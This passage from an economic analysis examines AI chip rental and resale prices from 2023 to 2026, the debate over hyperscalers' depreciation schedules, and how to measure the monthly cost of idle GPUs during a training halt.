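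Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton CITP's technology policy clinic, wrote in December 2025 that H100 rents had fallen 70% from their peak, from over $8 an hour to about $2.50. The data company Silicon Data put them at $2.10 that month. But the $8 price dates from the 2023 shortage, and customers who signed up for a year paid far less. The table gives two series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per hour. The contract figures are the midpoints of published ranges.

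| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| December 2025 | $1.73 | $2.81 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – |

Rent on the contract measure fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, or about 21% a year. The composite fell 34% a year from the second half of 2023 to October 2025.

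The two series differ because SemiAnalysis builds them differently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes the contract index, which is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. The firm publishes the 25th-to-75th-percentile range and checks it against actual deals, including a few it arranged itself. The prices assume that the customer pays about a quarter in advance. SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has a stake in the market, but it sees unpublished deals.

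The composite is an hourly average of prices from clouds, marketplaces and resellers, blended with the survey data. It gives hyperscalers more weight than smaller companies. The index excludes implausible jumps, and if a provider's price is missing, it uses the last available price for a limited time.

### List, spot and contract prices

A customer who rents on demand pays the posted price and can leave at any time. Posted prices may not reflect a shortage, because providers seldom change them. When demand rises, their chips sell out first, and the price goes up later, if at all. From October 2025 to March 2026, the composite fell by 1% while one-year contract prices rose by 38%, and by February on-demand H100s had sold out.

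Spot capacity is cheaper than on-demand capacity because the provider can take it back while the customer's job is running. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found a median spot discount of 46% for chips from 2020 to 2023 and about 60% for older ones.

Most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts. A provider will usually accept less per hour if it knows the chip will be busy, and it can borrow against a long contract. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of data center capacity, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million for five-year contracts. Some of that gap may come from when the contracts were signed, since rents rose sharply in 2026. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate for long contracts to be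 sure of having chips later.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Few people expected the rise. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away" (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100). SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market at about the same time.

By early 2026, coding agents and image and video generators were using far more computing than before. Memory prices had also risen sharply, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers, which kept new chips off the market while demand was growing. SemiAnalysis reports that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that by March they had already booked all the capacity due to open before August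 or September.

Rents were still high in the autumn, though they varied considerably. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions at smaller cloud companies was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the start of November, Sarı reported median posted prices for the H100 of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. These prices come from different samples, so the changes from $3.28 to $2.74 to $3.92 are not a trend.

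AI shares fell sharply in early November, and signs of a glut followed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some startups had committed to more servers than they could use.

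In the week to November 28, rents rose for the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more memory) and the B200, a Blackwell chip, while rent for the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week is too short to tell whether older chips are unaffected by the glut or their rents will just fall later.

### The A100 and older chips

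The A100's rent fell by about 18% a year over six years. At that rate, Silicon Data's price of $1.35 an hour in December 2025 implies a rent of about $4.10 when the chip came out in May 2020. Sarı gives a median posted price of $1.94 for November 2026. That would be a fall of only 11% a year from $4.10, though posted prices are higher than what customers pay.

CoreWeave announced in August 2026 that it had signed a new A100 contract running into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the chips' long lives to limited power supplies and older data centers. A building that lacks the power and cooling for the newest racks can still run A100s. 박 (2026), in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*, quotes the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who called it nonsense that GPUs are useless after three years. The contract is good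 evidence that A100s can still be rented out nine years after their launch, but not of the price.

The shortage supported prices less for chips older than the A100. In Sarı's index, the median posted price for a group of chips from before 2020, including the V100, fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22% a year. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The providers in the index vary from month to month, which may explain part of either change.

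### What used chips sell for

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the DumpsterCluster out of retired V100s, collected second-hand prices from eBay. The 16-gigabyte V100 launched at $10,000 in May 2018 and sold for $60 by March 2026, a loss of 99.4%, or 48% a year compounded. The 40-gigabyte A100 launched at $12,000 in May 2020 and sold for $1,900 by March 2026, a loss of 84.2%, or 27% a year compounded.

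The team fitted a curve to each chip's prices:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where t is the chip's age in months, τ sets the time scale and β sets how the rate of loss changes with age. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage every year. If β is above 1, the losses speed up. The fitted values of β are 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100.

The acceleration may be real, but the curves are a poor guide to young chips. The price data begin only three or four years after launch, and the A100's curve implies a loss of less than 0.1% in the first year. The V100's curve also fits poorly at later ages. It gives about $700 for May 2024, when the team was buying V100s in bulk for $215. The bulk price fell about 47% a year from launch to that purchase and about 50% a year from then to March 2026, so on these figures the V100 lost value at a nearly steady rate.

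Asking prices for used A100s are far higher. Hashrate Index found refurbished 40-gigabyte models listed at about $7,800 in early 2026, and IntuitionLabs gives the same figure for the third quarter. If a seller got $7,800, the chip would have lost only 7% a year since launch. Hashrate Index warns that private deals can close well below the listed price. A refurbished card from a dealer is also a different product from a bare module on eBay. So the A100's yearly loss on resale is between 7% and 27%, and the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

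Cao and colleagues use a second-hand H100 price of $18,500 in March 2026. A buyer who paid $30,000 in early 2023 would have lost about 15% a year.

### Why resale value can fall faster than rent

Rent is the price of using a chip for one hour. Its resale value depends on how many hours of use it has left and how much of the rent remains after running costs. Both of these amounts shrink as the chip ages.

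Suppose an H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, costs $0.34 an hour to run and is always busy. If its rent falls 20% a year, it reaches the shutdown point after about 8.8 years. The table shows the present value, at 10% interest, of what the chip and its share of the server will earn from each age until shutdown.

| Age | Rent per hour | Value of remaining earnings | Yearly loss of value over the previous two years |
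|---|---|---|---|
| New | $2.40 | $44,300 | – |
| 2 years | $1.54 | $22,500 | 29% |
| 4 years | $0.98 | $9,700 | 34% |
| 6 years | $0.63 | $2,900 | 45% |
| 8 years | $0.40 | $200 | 74% |

The chip's value falls faster than its rent from the start, and the gap widens with age. When this chip is as old as the V100 was in March 2026, it has lost 99.3% of its value, but its rent has fallen by only 83%. The V100 actually lost 99.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the numbers describe an H100, but it means a price of $60 is compatible with a fairly gentle fall in rent.

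A used chip also comes without power, cooling or a network. Kshirsagar points out that only companies that already have all three can use one, and that these are largely the same companies that are selling. Scarce power raises the value of an hour on a running chip, but not the value of an uninstalled chip. Buyers also take on more risk. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used V100s before installing them and kept 10% more than they needed.

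Owners seldom sell their chips. In *The Second Contract*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains that installed racks rarely move, and that the loan agreements of three GPU cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. When a contract ends, the owner keeps the chips and rents them out again at a new price. Rents are therefore a better guide than eBay prices to the value of a working cluster.

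### Can the secondary market support long lives?

Kshirsagar was answering a claim by Nvidia. When people asked how long its chips last, the company pointed to the secondary market, where chips that have finished training frontier models go on to inference and then to general scientific computing. If that works, he wrote, owners could justify spreading a chip's cost over five or six years even if it is competitive at the frontier for only one or two. He argued that it could work only if old chips had enough buyers, new chips did not swamp demand for them, and rents were high enough to confirm that demand. He thought all three conditions failed.

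He compared Nvidia's data center revenue, then over $115 billion a year, with the much smaller group of companies that might buy its old chips. He noted that most businesses rent AI services from hyperscalers and run no chips of their own. But a hyperscaler that moves its H100s from training to inference can serve those businesses itself, so it doesn't need a second-hand buyer.

Demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has also created more uses for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Running such a model on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy, which is rare. Ornn sells data on chip rents, so it benefits from interest in this market.

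Still, AI labs renewed their contracts for H100s and H200s in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, so few of those chips became available to anyone else. That year was therefore not much of a test of whether there are enough buyers. Nobody knows what price would clear the market if the labs gave up most of their H100s in the same year.

On new supply, Kshirsagar compared old GPUs to used Teslas, which lost 25% to 30% of their value a year after the company cut the price of its new cars. He argued that each new generation of GPUs, arriving every 12 to 18 months, lowers the value of older ones in the same way. H100 rents fell through most of 2025 as Blackwell sales grew, then rose while Blackwell was still spreading because demand grew faster than supply. Better software also helped. The research firm Alpine Macro estimated, in a note Fortune reported in December 2025, that software can make an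 A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. The surplus of late November 2026 tests this condition better than anything earlier in the year, but it has only begun.

His evidence on rents was already weak when he wrote. He said that H100 and A100 rents had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin, but the H100's rent of $2.10 an hour is about three to nine times what the chip costs to run, depending on the price of electricity and whether the owner can avoid the hosting cost. He also took the narrow gap between the H100's rent and the A100's $1.35 as a bad sign. It could equally mean that the A100 was keeping its value well, since it earned 64% as much as the H100 despite being much slower. In 2026 rents moved further from his description.

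The rise refutes the prediction that old chips would become nearly worthless as soon as Blackwell arrived in volume. It also shows that a three-year-old chip can earn as much as it did when new, at least for a while.

A chip's hourly rent is the amount of useful work it does in an hour multiplied by the market price of that work. An H100 does as much work as ever, so its rent rose in 2026 because the price of the work went up. That rise doesn't refute obsolescence, because new chips bring the price down only when there are enough of them. At 10% interest and 33% depreciation, the $11,200 worth of GB300 capacity that matches one H100 on paper has a user cost of about $0.55 an hour. If servers and networking double that and running costs add $0.34, the total is about $1.45. An H100 that rents for $2.74 could therefore lose almost half its rent if new chips became plentiful, even with no further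 technical progress.

The investor Michael Burry has accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation. One year of good rents is not enough to tell whether he is right. Whether a useful life of five or six years is justified depends on rents over the whole period, and most H100s have not yet reached their fifth year.

### Yearly rates of loss

Each rate in the table is the constant yearly loss that connects the first price to the last. Rates are high when a series starts in the 2023 shortage and low when it ends in the 2026 shortage, so the choice of dates matters about as much as the choice of method. Most of the longer series that avoid both shortages give rates between 18% and 33% a year. The V100's 48% is for a chip near the end of its life and would be a bad assumption for a new one.

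| Method | Chip and price | Period | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | All AI chips, Epoch AI's trend | 2023 to 2025 | 33% (range 26% to 40%) |
| Replacement value | H100 matched with GB300s | Early 2023 to end of 2025 | 30% |
| Rent | H100, shortage peak of $8 to $2.10 | Mid-2023 (assumed) to December 2025 | 41% |
| Rent | H100, composite index | Second half of 2023 to March 2026 | 30% |
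| Rent | H100, one-year contract | First half of 2023 to October 2025 | 21% |
| Rent | H100, one-year contract | First half of 2023 to April 2026 | 8% |
| Rent | H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | None (38% gain in five months) |
| Rent | A100 | Six years from 2020 | 18% |
| Rent | Chips from before 2020, posted price | October 2024 to November 2026 | 22% |
| Resale | V100 (16 GB), second-hand price | May 2018 to March 2026 | 48% |
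| Resale | A100 (40 GB), second-hand price | May 2020 to March 2026 | 27% |
| Resale | A100 (40 GB), dealers' asking price | May 2020 to early 2026 | 7% |
| Resale | H100, second-hand price | Early 2023 to March 2026 | 15% |

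## Were hyperscalers understating how fast their chips lose value?

In most of the longer price series, AI chips lose 18% to 33% of their value a year. Hyperscalers generally record between a sixth and a fifth of a server's cost as depreciation each year, so book depreciation seems slower than the actual loss of value, at least while a chip is new. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 US housing crash, described this kind of accounting as fraud. The dispute matters for estimating the cost of a training halt because book depreciation is the easiest figure to find, and at least one fund manager has used it to price idle chips.

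### Longer lives, then a split

The companies don't list AI chips separately in their accounts. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that the chips are included in "servers and network equipment", so the published useful lives also cover ordinary servers. Useful lives of three or four years used to be common, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened theirs, most of them more than once.

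The table shows the largest changes for which amounts are available. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects Amazon's statements, Alphabet (2024) published its figures with its annual results, and Sean lists CoreWeave's.

| Company | Effective from | Change for servers | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | 4 to 5 years | $3.6 billion less depreciation |
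| Alphabet | January 2023 | 4 to 6 years | $3.9 billion less depreciation |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | 5 to 6 years | $20 million less in expenses |
| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 to 6 years | $3.2 billion less depreciation |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 to 5 years, for some equipment | $1.4 billion more depreciation |
| Meta | January 2025 | To 5.5 years, for most equipment | $2.9 billion less depreciation |

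Meta moved to a five-year server life in early 2023, a day before Google announced its change, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google increases server life to six years will save billions of dollars* (2023).

Alphabet's depreciation fell by 11% in 2023, although the company spent $32 billion on property and equipment that year. Without the change, depreciation would have risen by about 18%. The change added $3.0 billion to net income, or 4% of the total.

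Amazon and Meta then went in opposite directions in the same month. Amazon's *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures* attributes the shorter life to faster technological development, particularly in AI. For the same reason, Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment early. This cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, and it expected a further $0.6 billion in 2025. (It also lengthened the life of its heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen, which it expected to add $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025.)

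Meta (2025) announced its half-year extension with its 2024 results. Meta's annual report, as quoted by Hudson Labs, put the effect at $2.92 billion less depreciation and $2.59 billion more net income. The servers and network equipment Meta held at the end of 2024 had cost $68.4 billion. Spreading that cost over 5.5 years instead of 5 lowers annual depreciation by only about $1.2 billion, less than half the reported reduction.

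Much of the difference probably comes from how companies apply a new estimate. They spread the remaining book value over the new remaining life, without restating past years. A server with one year left on a five-year schedule has a fifth of its cost left to depreciate. If the owner extends the schedule by half a year, next year's charge for that server falls by a third, compared with 9% for a new server. Cooper considers this treatment one of two real weaknesses in the accounting, because it distorts depreciation as a measure of performance.

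Sean's October 2026 survey of the latest annual reports lists no further changes. Alphabet and CoreWeave use six years, Amazon five or six, Meta five to 5.5, and Microsoft a range of two to six. All of these reports except Microsoft's cover 2025, so a change made during 2026 might not appear in them.

### Burry's $176 billion

Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that, by Burry's figures, this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. According to *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025), Burry argues that companies replace this hardware every two or three years, so spreading its cost over four to six years is too slow.

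Burry was betting against AI companies, as the title of Roytburg's article indicates, and stood to gain if investors came to agree with him. He had also just deregistered his investment firm, so he no longer had to publish its holdings.

The size of the estimate is plausible if the premise is right. Zeoli puts capital spending by the four largest buyers at about $230 billion in 2024, $380 billion in 2025 and $670 billion in 2026. The yearly depreciation charge is a sixth of a server's cost over a six-year life and a third over a three-year life. If half of the spending buys servers, and each year's purchases start to depreciate the following January, the longer life lowers depreciation by $51 billion in 2026 and $107 billion in 2027, or almost $160 billion over the two years.

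However, a longer life only delays the expense. In years four to six, the owner still records depreciation on servers that a three-year schedule would have written off. If a company bought the same amount every year, both schedules would eventually produce the same total charge each year. Burry's figure is large because spending was growing fast. Roytburg also cites a September 2025 estimate by The Economist that a three-year life would lower the annual pre-tax profits of five large companies by $26 billion, or about 8%. Burry's average is $59 billion a year, probably largely because he was looking ahead to much bigger fleets.

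The premise is weak, because Nvidia's yearly releases do not show that owners replace their chips every two or three years. A growing company can add new chips and keep the old ones. Zeoli notes that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 eight years after its launch and Google Cloud retired the older P100 after nine. Some of the retired chips were younger than that, because cloud companies keep buying a model after its launch. But six-year-old A100s still earn several times their running costs, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year life, and even harder with the one or two years that Roytburg quotes from another critic, the analyst Richard Jarc.

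### The replies

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because of the utilization and longevity they observe, according to a CNBC report that National Law Review cites. The customers' accounting can't settle the matter, because that accounting is what Burry was attacking. Their observations would be better evidence, but Nvidia has an interest in buyers believing that its chips last. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a different argument in November 2026, saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

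CoreWeave has more at stake than the hyperscalers because GPUs are central to its business. Its best evidence for a six-year life is the A100 contract that runs into 2029. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's lenders had also agreed to straight-line depreciation over six years, with the GPUs worth nothing at the end. This is weaker evidence because, as Zeoli points out, borrowers repay GPU-backed loans over three to five years, while the customer's contract is still running. A lender that has already been repaid loses little if the chip turns out to be worthless in year six.

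Cooper defends the hyperscalers on more general grounds. Under both US and international accounting rules, useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset. Amazon and Meta can therefore correctly choose different lives for similar servers if they plan to replace them at different times.

Cooper adds that resale value narrows the gap in yearly depreciation between short and long chip lives. Suppose a company expects to sell a $40,000 chip after three years for $12,100, its replacement value by then at Epoch AI's rate of progress. The company records $9,300 a year in depreciation. A company that keeps the chip for six years and expects nothing at the end records $6,667 a year. Halving the life therefore raises yearly depreciation by 40%, rather than doubling it as it would if the chip had no resale value.

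Cooper also argues that companies have a reason to choose realistic useful lives for their equipment, because overlong ones lead to embarrassing charges later, as Amazon's early retirement of equipment shows. But Cooper concedes that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors. A company whose fleet is growing quickly can also report several good years before it has to take the charges.

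Still, the available evidence does not support an accusation of fraud. National Law Review explains that US accounting rules treat a change in useful life as a revised estimate, which the company must be able to support and auditors can examine. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also disclosed how much their changes affected profit, so investors could adjust for them.

Cooper's other concern is that US rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $40,000 system consists of $30,000 of GPUs that last five years and $10,000 of other equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating them separately gives a charge of $7,000 a year for the first five years and $1,000 a year for the next five. Using a single average life, weighted by cost, gives $6,400 a year for 6.25 years, so the early charge is too low even though the company estimated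 each part's life correctly.

### What outsiders can find out

Both Burry's critics and his supporters have little data. Meta reported that its servers and network equipment had a total cost of $98.0 billion at the end of 2025, but this total doesn't show how many AI chips it has or how old they are. Rajgopal therefore estimated the number and age of Meta's chips from public information and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have and doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

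Rajgopal separates three questions that people in this dispute tend to treat as one: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to stay competitive, and whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital. The fact that old chips still work doesn't settle any of these. A company can depreciate its chips sensibly and still have bought too many. It may also need to spend far more than its depreciation to keep up with rivals, even if none of its chips has failed. Rajgopal wants companies to publish a table of their chip fleets that investors can audit.

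### One H100 under three schedules

Zeoli thinks the real problem is timing, not the useful life people argue about. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It is rented 70% of the time at spot prices and costs $0.40 an hour to run. For the last three years, he assumes a rent of $2.35 an hour.

The table compares this cash with three ways of depreciating the $40,000. Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. Sum-of-years'-digits, a common front-loaded method, charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on, where 21 is the sum of the numbers from one to six.

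| Year | Net cash earned | Straight-line, six years | Straight-line, three years | Sum-of-years'-digits, six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $13,300 | $11,400 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $13,300 | $9,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $13,300 | $7,600 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | – | $5,700 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | – | $3,800 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | – | $1,900 |

Half of the $101,000 arrives in the first two years. Under six-year straight-line depreciation, the chip's yearly profit falls from $25,800 to $5,300, although the chip does the same work throughout. Zeoli argues that front-loaded depreciation follows the cash closely, and that nobody in the industry uses it. According to National Law Review, US rules would allow it because they accept any systematic and rational method.

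The fit is less close than Zeoli suggests. In the first year, the chip earns 32% of its total cash and the front-loaded method charges 29% of its cost, which is much closer than the straight-line method's 17%. But the straight-line method is closer in years two, three and six.

The example also depends heavily on the spot prices of the 2023 shortage. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices fell from $2.98 to $1.70 over the period. An owner who rented out the same hours at those prices would have netted about $15,800, $9,800 and $8,000 in the first three years. If the remaining years follow Zeoli's assumption, 37% of the cash arrives in the first two years. Straight-line depreciation charges 33% of the cost over those two years and the front-loaded method charges 52%, so the straight-line method fits this owner's cash flow better.

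A depreciation schedule can be tested against replacement value as well as cash. The next table compares the chip's book value with its replacement value at the end of each year, assuming that computing per dollar grows by 49% a year.

| End of year | Replacement value | Straight-line, six years | Straight-line, three years | Sum-of-years'-digits, six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26,800 | $33,300 | $26,700 | $28,600 |
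| 2 | $18,000 | $26,700 | $13,300 | $19,000 |
| 3 | $12,100 | $20,000 | $0 | $11,400 |
| 4 | $8,100 | $13,300 | $0 | $5,700 |
| 5 | $5,400 | $6,700 | $0 | $1,900 |
| 6 | $3,700 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Depreciating a chip over three years gives almost exactly the right book value after one year, but a value far too low after three, when the book value is zero and the chip is still useful. Six-year straight-line depreciation leaves the book value 48% too high after two years and 65% too high after three. The front-loaded schedule stays close to the chip's actual value for three years and then falls too low.

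By this measure, the hyperscalers do understate how fast young chips lose value, mainly because they spread the cost evenly over each chip's life. The six-year life they assume is defensible. The understatement would be smaller if new chips were scarce.

Companies that rent out other equipment follow the market more closely. Zeoli notes that car rental companies base depreciation on used-car prices and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 after the resale value of electric cars fell. GPU owners would find it harder to base depreciation on resale prices, because few of them sell their chips and the available prices vary widely.

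### How growth hides the problem

If straight-line depreciation charges too little for young chips and too much for old ones, the errors cancel out for a company with an even mix of ages, but the hyperscalers have mostly young chips. In Zeoli's model, if the number of chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old. Straight-line depreciation then equals 31% of the fleet's net cash, compared with 40% if the fleet isn't growing. Under the front-loaded method, the share is 40% or 41% in both cases.

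By Zeoli's figures, fast growth lifts reported margins by about nine percentage points, and they fall back when growth stops. A training halt that stopped purchases would therefore lower margins even if every existing chip stayed in use, and an investor might mistake the end of an accounting benefit for a cost of the halt. But with the contract prices above, the same calculation gives margins of 55% with growth and 57% without it, so the distortion could be much smaller.

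### What happens in the accounts when chips stand idle

Under US rules, as under international ones, a company generally keeps depreciating an idle chip, because it may not treat a temporarily idle asset as abandoned. If it decides to retire the chip early, it shortens the chip's estimated remaining life and depreciates it faster. If the chip qualifies as held for sale, the company stops depreciating it under both sets of rules and carries it at no more than its fair value less the cost of selling it.

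US companies record unfinished projects, including chips awaiting installation, as construction in progress and don't depreciate them until they enter service, according to National Law Review. Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, up from $26.8 billion a year earlier, though this includes buildings as well as equipment. International rules start depreciation when an asset is in place and ready to use, even if nobody uses it. A cluster that was ready just before a halt would therefore depreciate throughout the halt, while identical chips still awaiting installation would not, although both would become obsolete at the same speed.

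A halt may also force a write-down. The international standard on impairment lists an asset becoming idle among the signs that a company should test its value, and the US standard lists a significant adverse change in how a company uses the asset. The US test, described in the first section, compares book value with the undiscounted cash the asset is expected to generate. If the asset fails, the company writes it down to fair value. The international test compares book value with the higher of the asset's discounted value in use and its fair value less selling costs.

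Suppose a halt idles the two-year-old chip from the first section for the next year, when it would have earned $10,000, and after that the chip earns what it would have earned anyway. Its expected cash falls from $33,000 to $23,000, and its value in use falls from $25,900 to $16,800. If a dealer would still pay $15,000 for it and selling costs nothing, the accounts change as follows.

| Useful life | Book value before the halt | Depreciation for the idle year, without a write-down | Write-down under US rules | Write-down under international rules |
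|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $20,000 | $10,000 | None | $3,200 |
| 6 years | $26,700 | $6,700 | $11,700 | $9,800 |
| 8 years | $30,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $13,200 |

The owner gives up the same $10,000 of cash in every row, but the write-down ranges from nothing to $15,000, depending on the country's accounting rules and the useful life the owner chose two years earlier. Even without a halt, the international test would require write-downs of about $700 and $4,100 in the last two rows if something else prompted the owner to run it. If the halt ended early, international rules could require the owner to reverse part of the write-down, but US rules would not allow this for a chip the owner kept using.

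One idle cluster might not cause a write-down, because a company could test the idle chips for impairment together with a profitable cloud business that earns enough to cover their value. A lab that rents its chips has no chips to write down, though it may have to keep paying rent.

Jim Morrow, the founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, has used depreciation to put a price on idleness. He told Roytburg that when $35 billion of GPUs sit without power, a billion dollars of depreciation burns every month. That rate implies a life of just under three years. With the six-year life that many owners use, the figure would be $490 million a month. If the GPUs were waiting for their first connection to the grid, a US company would probably record no depreciation at all. (Roytburg notes that Morrow has no long positions in technology, meaning investments that gain when prices rise, and that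 he would benefit if the valuations of big technology companies fell.)

No choice of useful life would fix this calculation. Under the straight-line method, a company records the same depreciation each month whether its GPUs are working or sitting idle for lack of power or customers. When they sit idle, the company loses the revenue they would have earned, less the cost of running them, but its accounts do not record revenue it never received.

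## How much value does an idle chip lose per month?

Obsolescence took $22,000 from both of the $40,000 chips in the first section, the one that worked for two years and the one that stayed switched off. The cost of idleness must therefore come from what happened only to the working chip, which earned money, used electricity and wore out a little. For any period,

idle cost = rent forgone − running costs saved − wear avoided.

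For a company that uses its own chips, the value of the work takes the place of rent.

### Counting the same loss twice

The cost of idling a chip is the lost rent, without depreciation added, because the chip loses value whether or not it works. Suppose a halt idles the chip for its third year, when it would have earned $10,000 after running costs and its replacement value falls from $18,000 to $12,100. At the end of the year, the owner of a working chip has $10,000 in cash and a chip worth $12,100, while the owner of an idle chip has only the chip. The idle year has therefore cost $10,000. Adding the $5,900 fall in value would overstate the cost as $15,900.

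Owners normally recover depreciation through rent, so adding depreciation to lost rent would count it twice. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the hourly cost of an A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, at about $0.79, including depreciation. An owner who charged that much would recover the depreciation from customers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value of AI per unit of energy, treats energy in a similar way. It prices computing at published rental rates and does not add energy costs, because those rates already include them.

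The purchase price is a sunk cost whether the chip runs or not. Loan payments also continue either way, although an owner with no income from idle chips may struggle to make them. A company that expects a halt can save only the $40,000 price of a chip it hasn't yet bought.

Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, models a one-megawatt site with 720 chips, mostly using assumed inputs. Recovering the $51.8 million of capital, with interest, takes $16.7 million a year, or 87% of the site's total cost, while electricity accounts for less than 4%. The calculation appears to write off the building over four years along with the chips, which makes the $16.7 million too high. Kingsley concludes that chips lose their value through lack of use, because nobody can store an unsold hour of chip time and sell it later.

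The $16.7 million capital charge accrues whether the site is busy or idle, so it is not the cost of idling. That cost is the revenue lost minus the electricity saved. At Kingsley's default price of $0.50 per million tokens, the site brings in about $6.1 million a year, and idling it would save about $0.7 million of electricity. The idle cost is therefore about $5.4 million a year, a third of the capital charge. At that price the site was not worth building, but switching it off now would add to the owner's losses.

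The idle cost equals the capital charge only when the site breaks even, which in this model happens at a price of $1.56 per million tokens. At that price, revenue minus all operating costs equals the capital charge of $16.7 million.

### User cost

Competition tends to push rents toward the break-even point. When rents are above it, companies buy more chips to rent out, and the extra supply brings rents down. When rents are below it, companies stop buying until demand catches up. The economist Dale Jorgenson built a theory of investment on the break-even rent, or user cost, in *Capital Theory and Investment Behavior* (1963).

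Suppose a company buys a chip for its current value V, rents it out for a short time and sells it. To break even, it must earn enough to cover interest on V and the fall in the chip's value. Per year, this means

net rent = (r + d) × V,

where net rent is rent after running costs, r is the interest rate and d is the continuous yearly rate at which the chip loses value. Jorgenson's own formula also includes taxes, and it has separate terms for physical wear and for changes in the price of the equipment. For AI chips, the price term makes up nearly all of d.

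A d of 0.40 means the chip loses 33% of its value in a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that computing per dollar grows by 49% a year. A d of 0.20 means a loss of 18% a year, the rate at which the A100's rent fell over six years. If r is 10%, the chip must earn 50% of its current value a year in the fast case and 30% in the slow case. Dividing by 12 gives a monthly idle cost of 4.2% or 2.5% of the chip's current value.

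Selling the chip gives nearly the same figure. In March 2026, a second-hand H100 cost about $18,500. If its owner sold it at the start of a one-month halt and bought an identical one at the end, with d at 0.40, the replacement would cost about $610 less and the money would earn about $150 in interest, a total gain of $760. An owner who keeps the chip idle gives up that gain, which is why depreciation is a cost of holding an idle chip. The owner could not both sell the chip and rent it out for the month, so the idle cost is the larger of the two gains, not their sum. In practice, few owners could sell a cluster and buy it back, so rent is the realistic measure.

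Jorgenson's rule also explains why the speed of obsolescence matters even though it affects working and idle chips equally. Compare the chip with a machine that loses 40% of its value a year purely because work wears it out. Its rent must also cover 50% of its value a year. But if it stands idle, it keeps its value and can do the work later, so idling costs the owner only the interest, or 0.8% of its value a month. The general formula is

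yearly idle cost = (r + d − w) × V,

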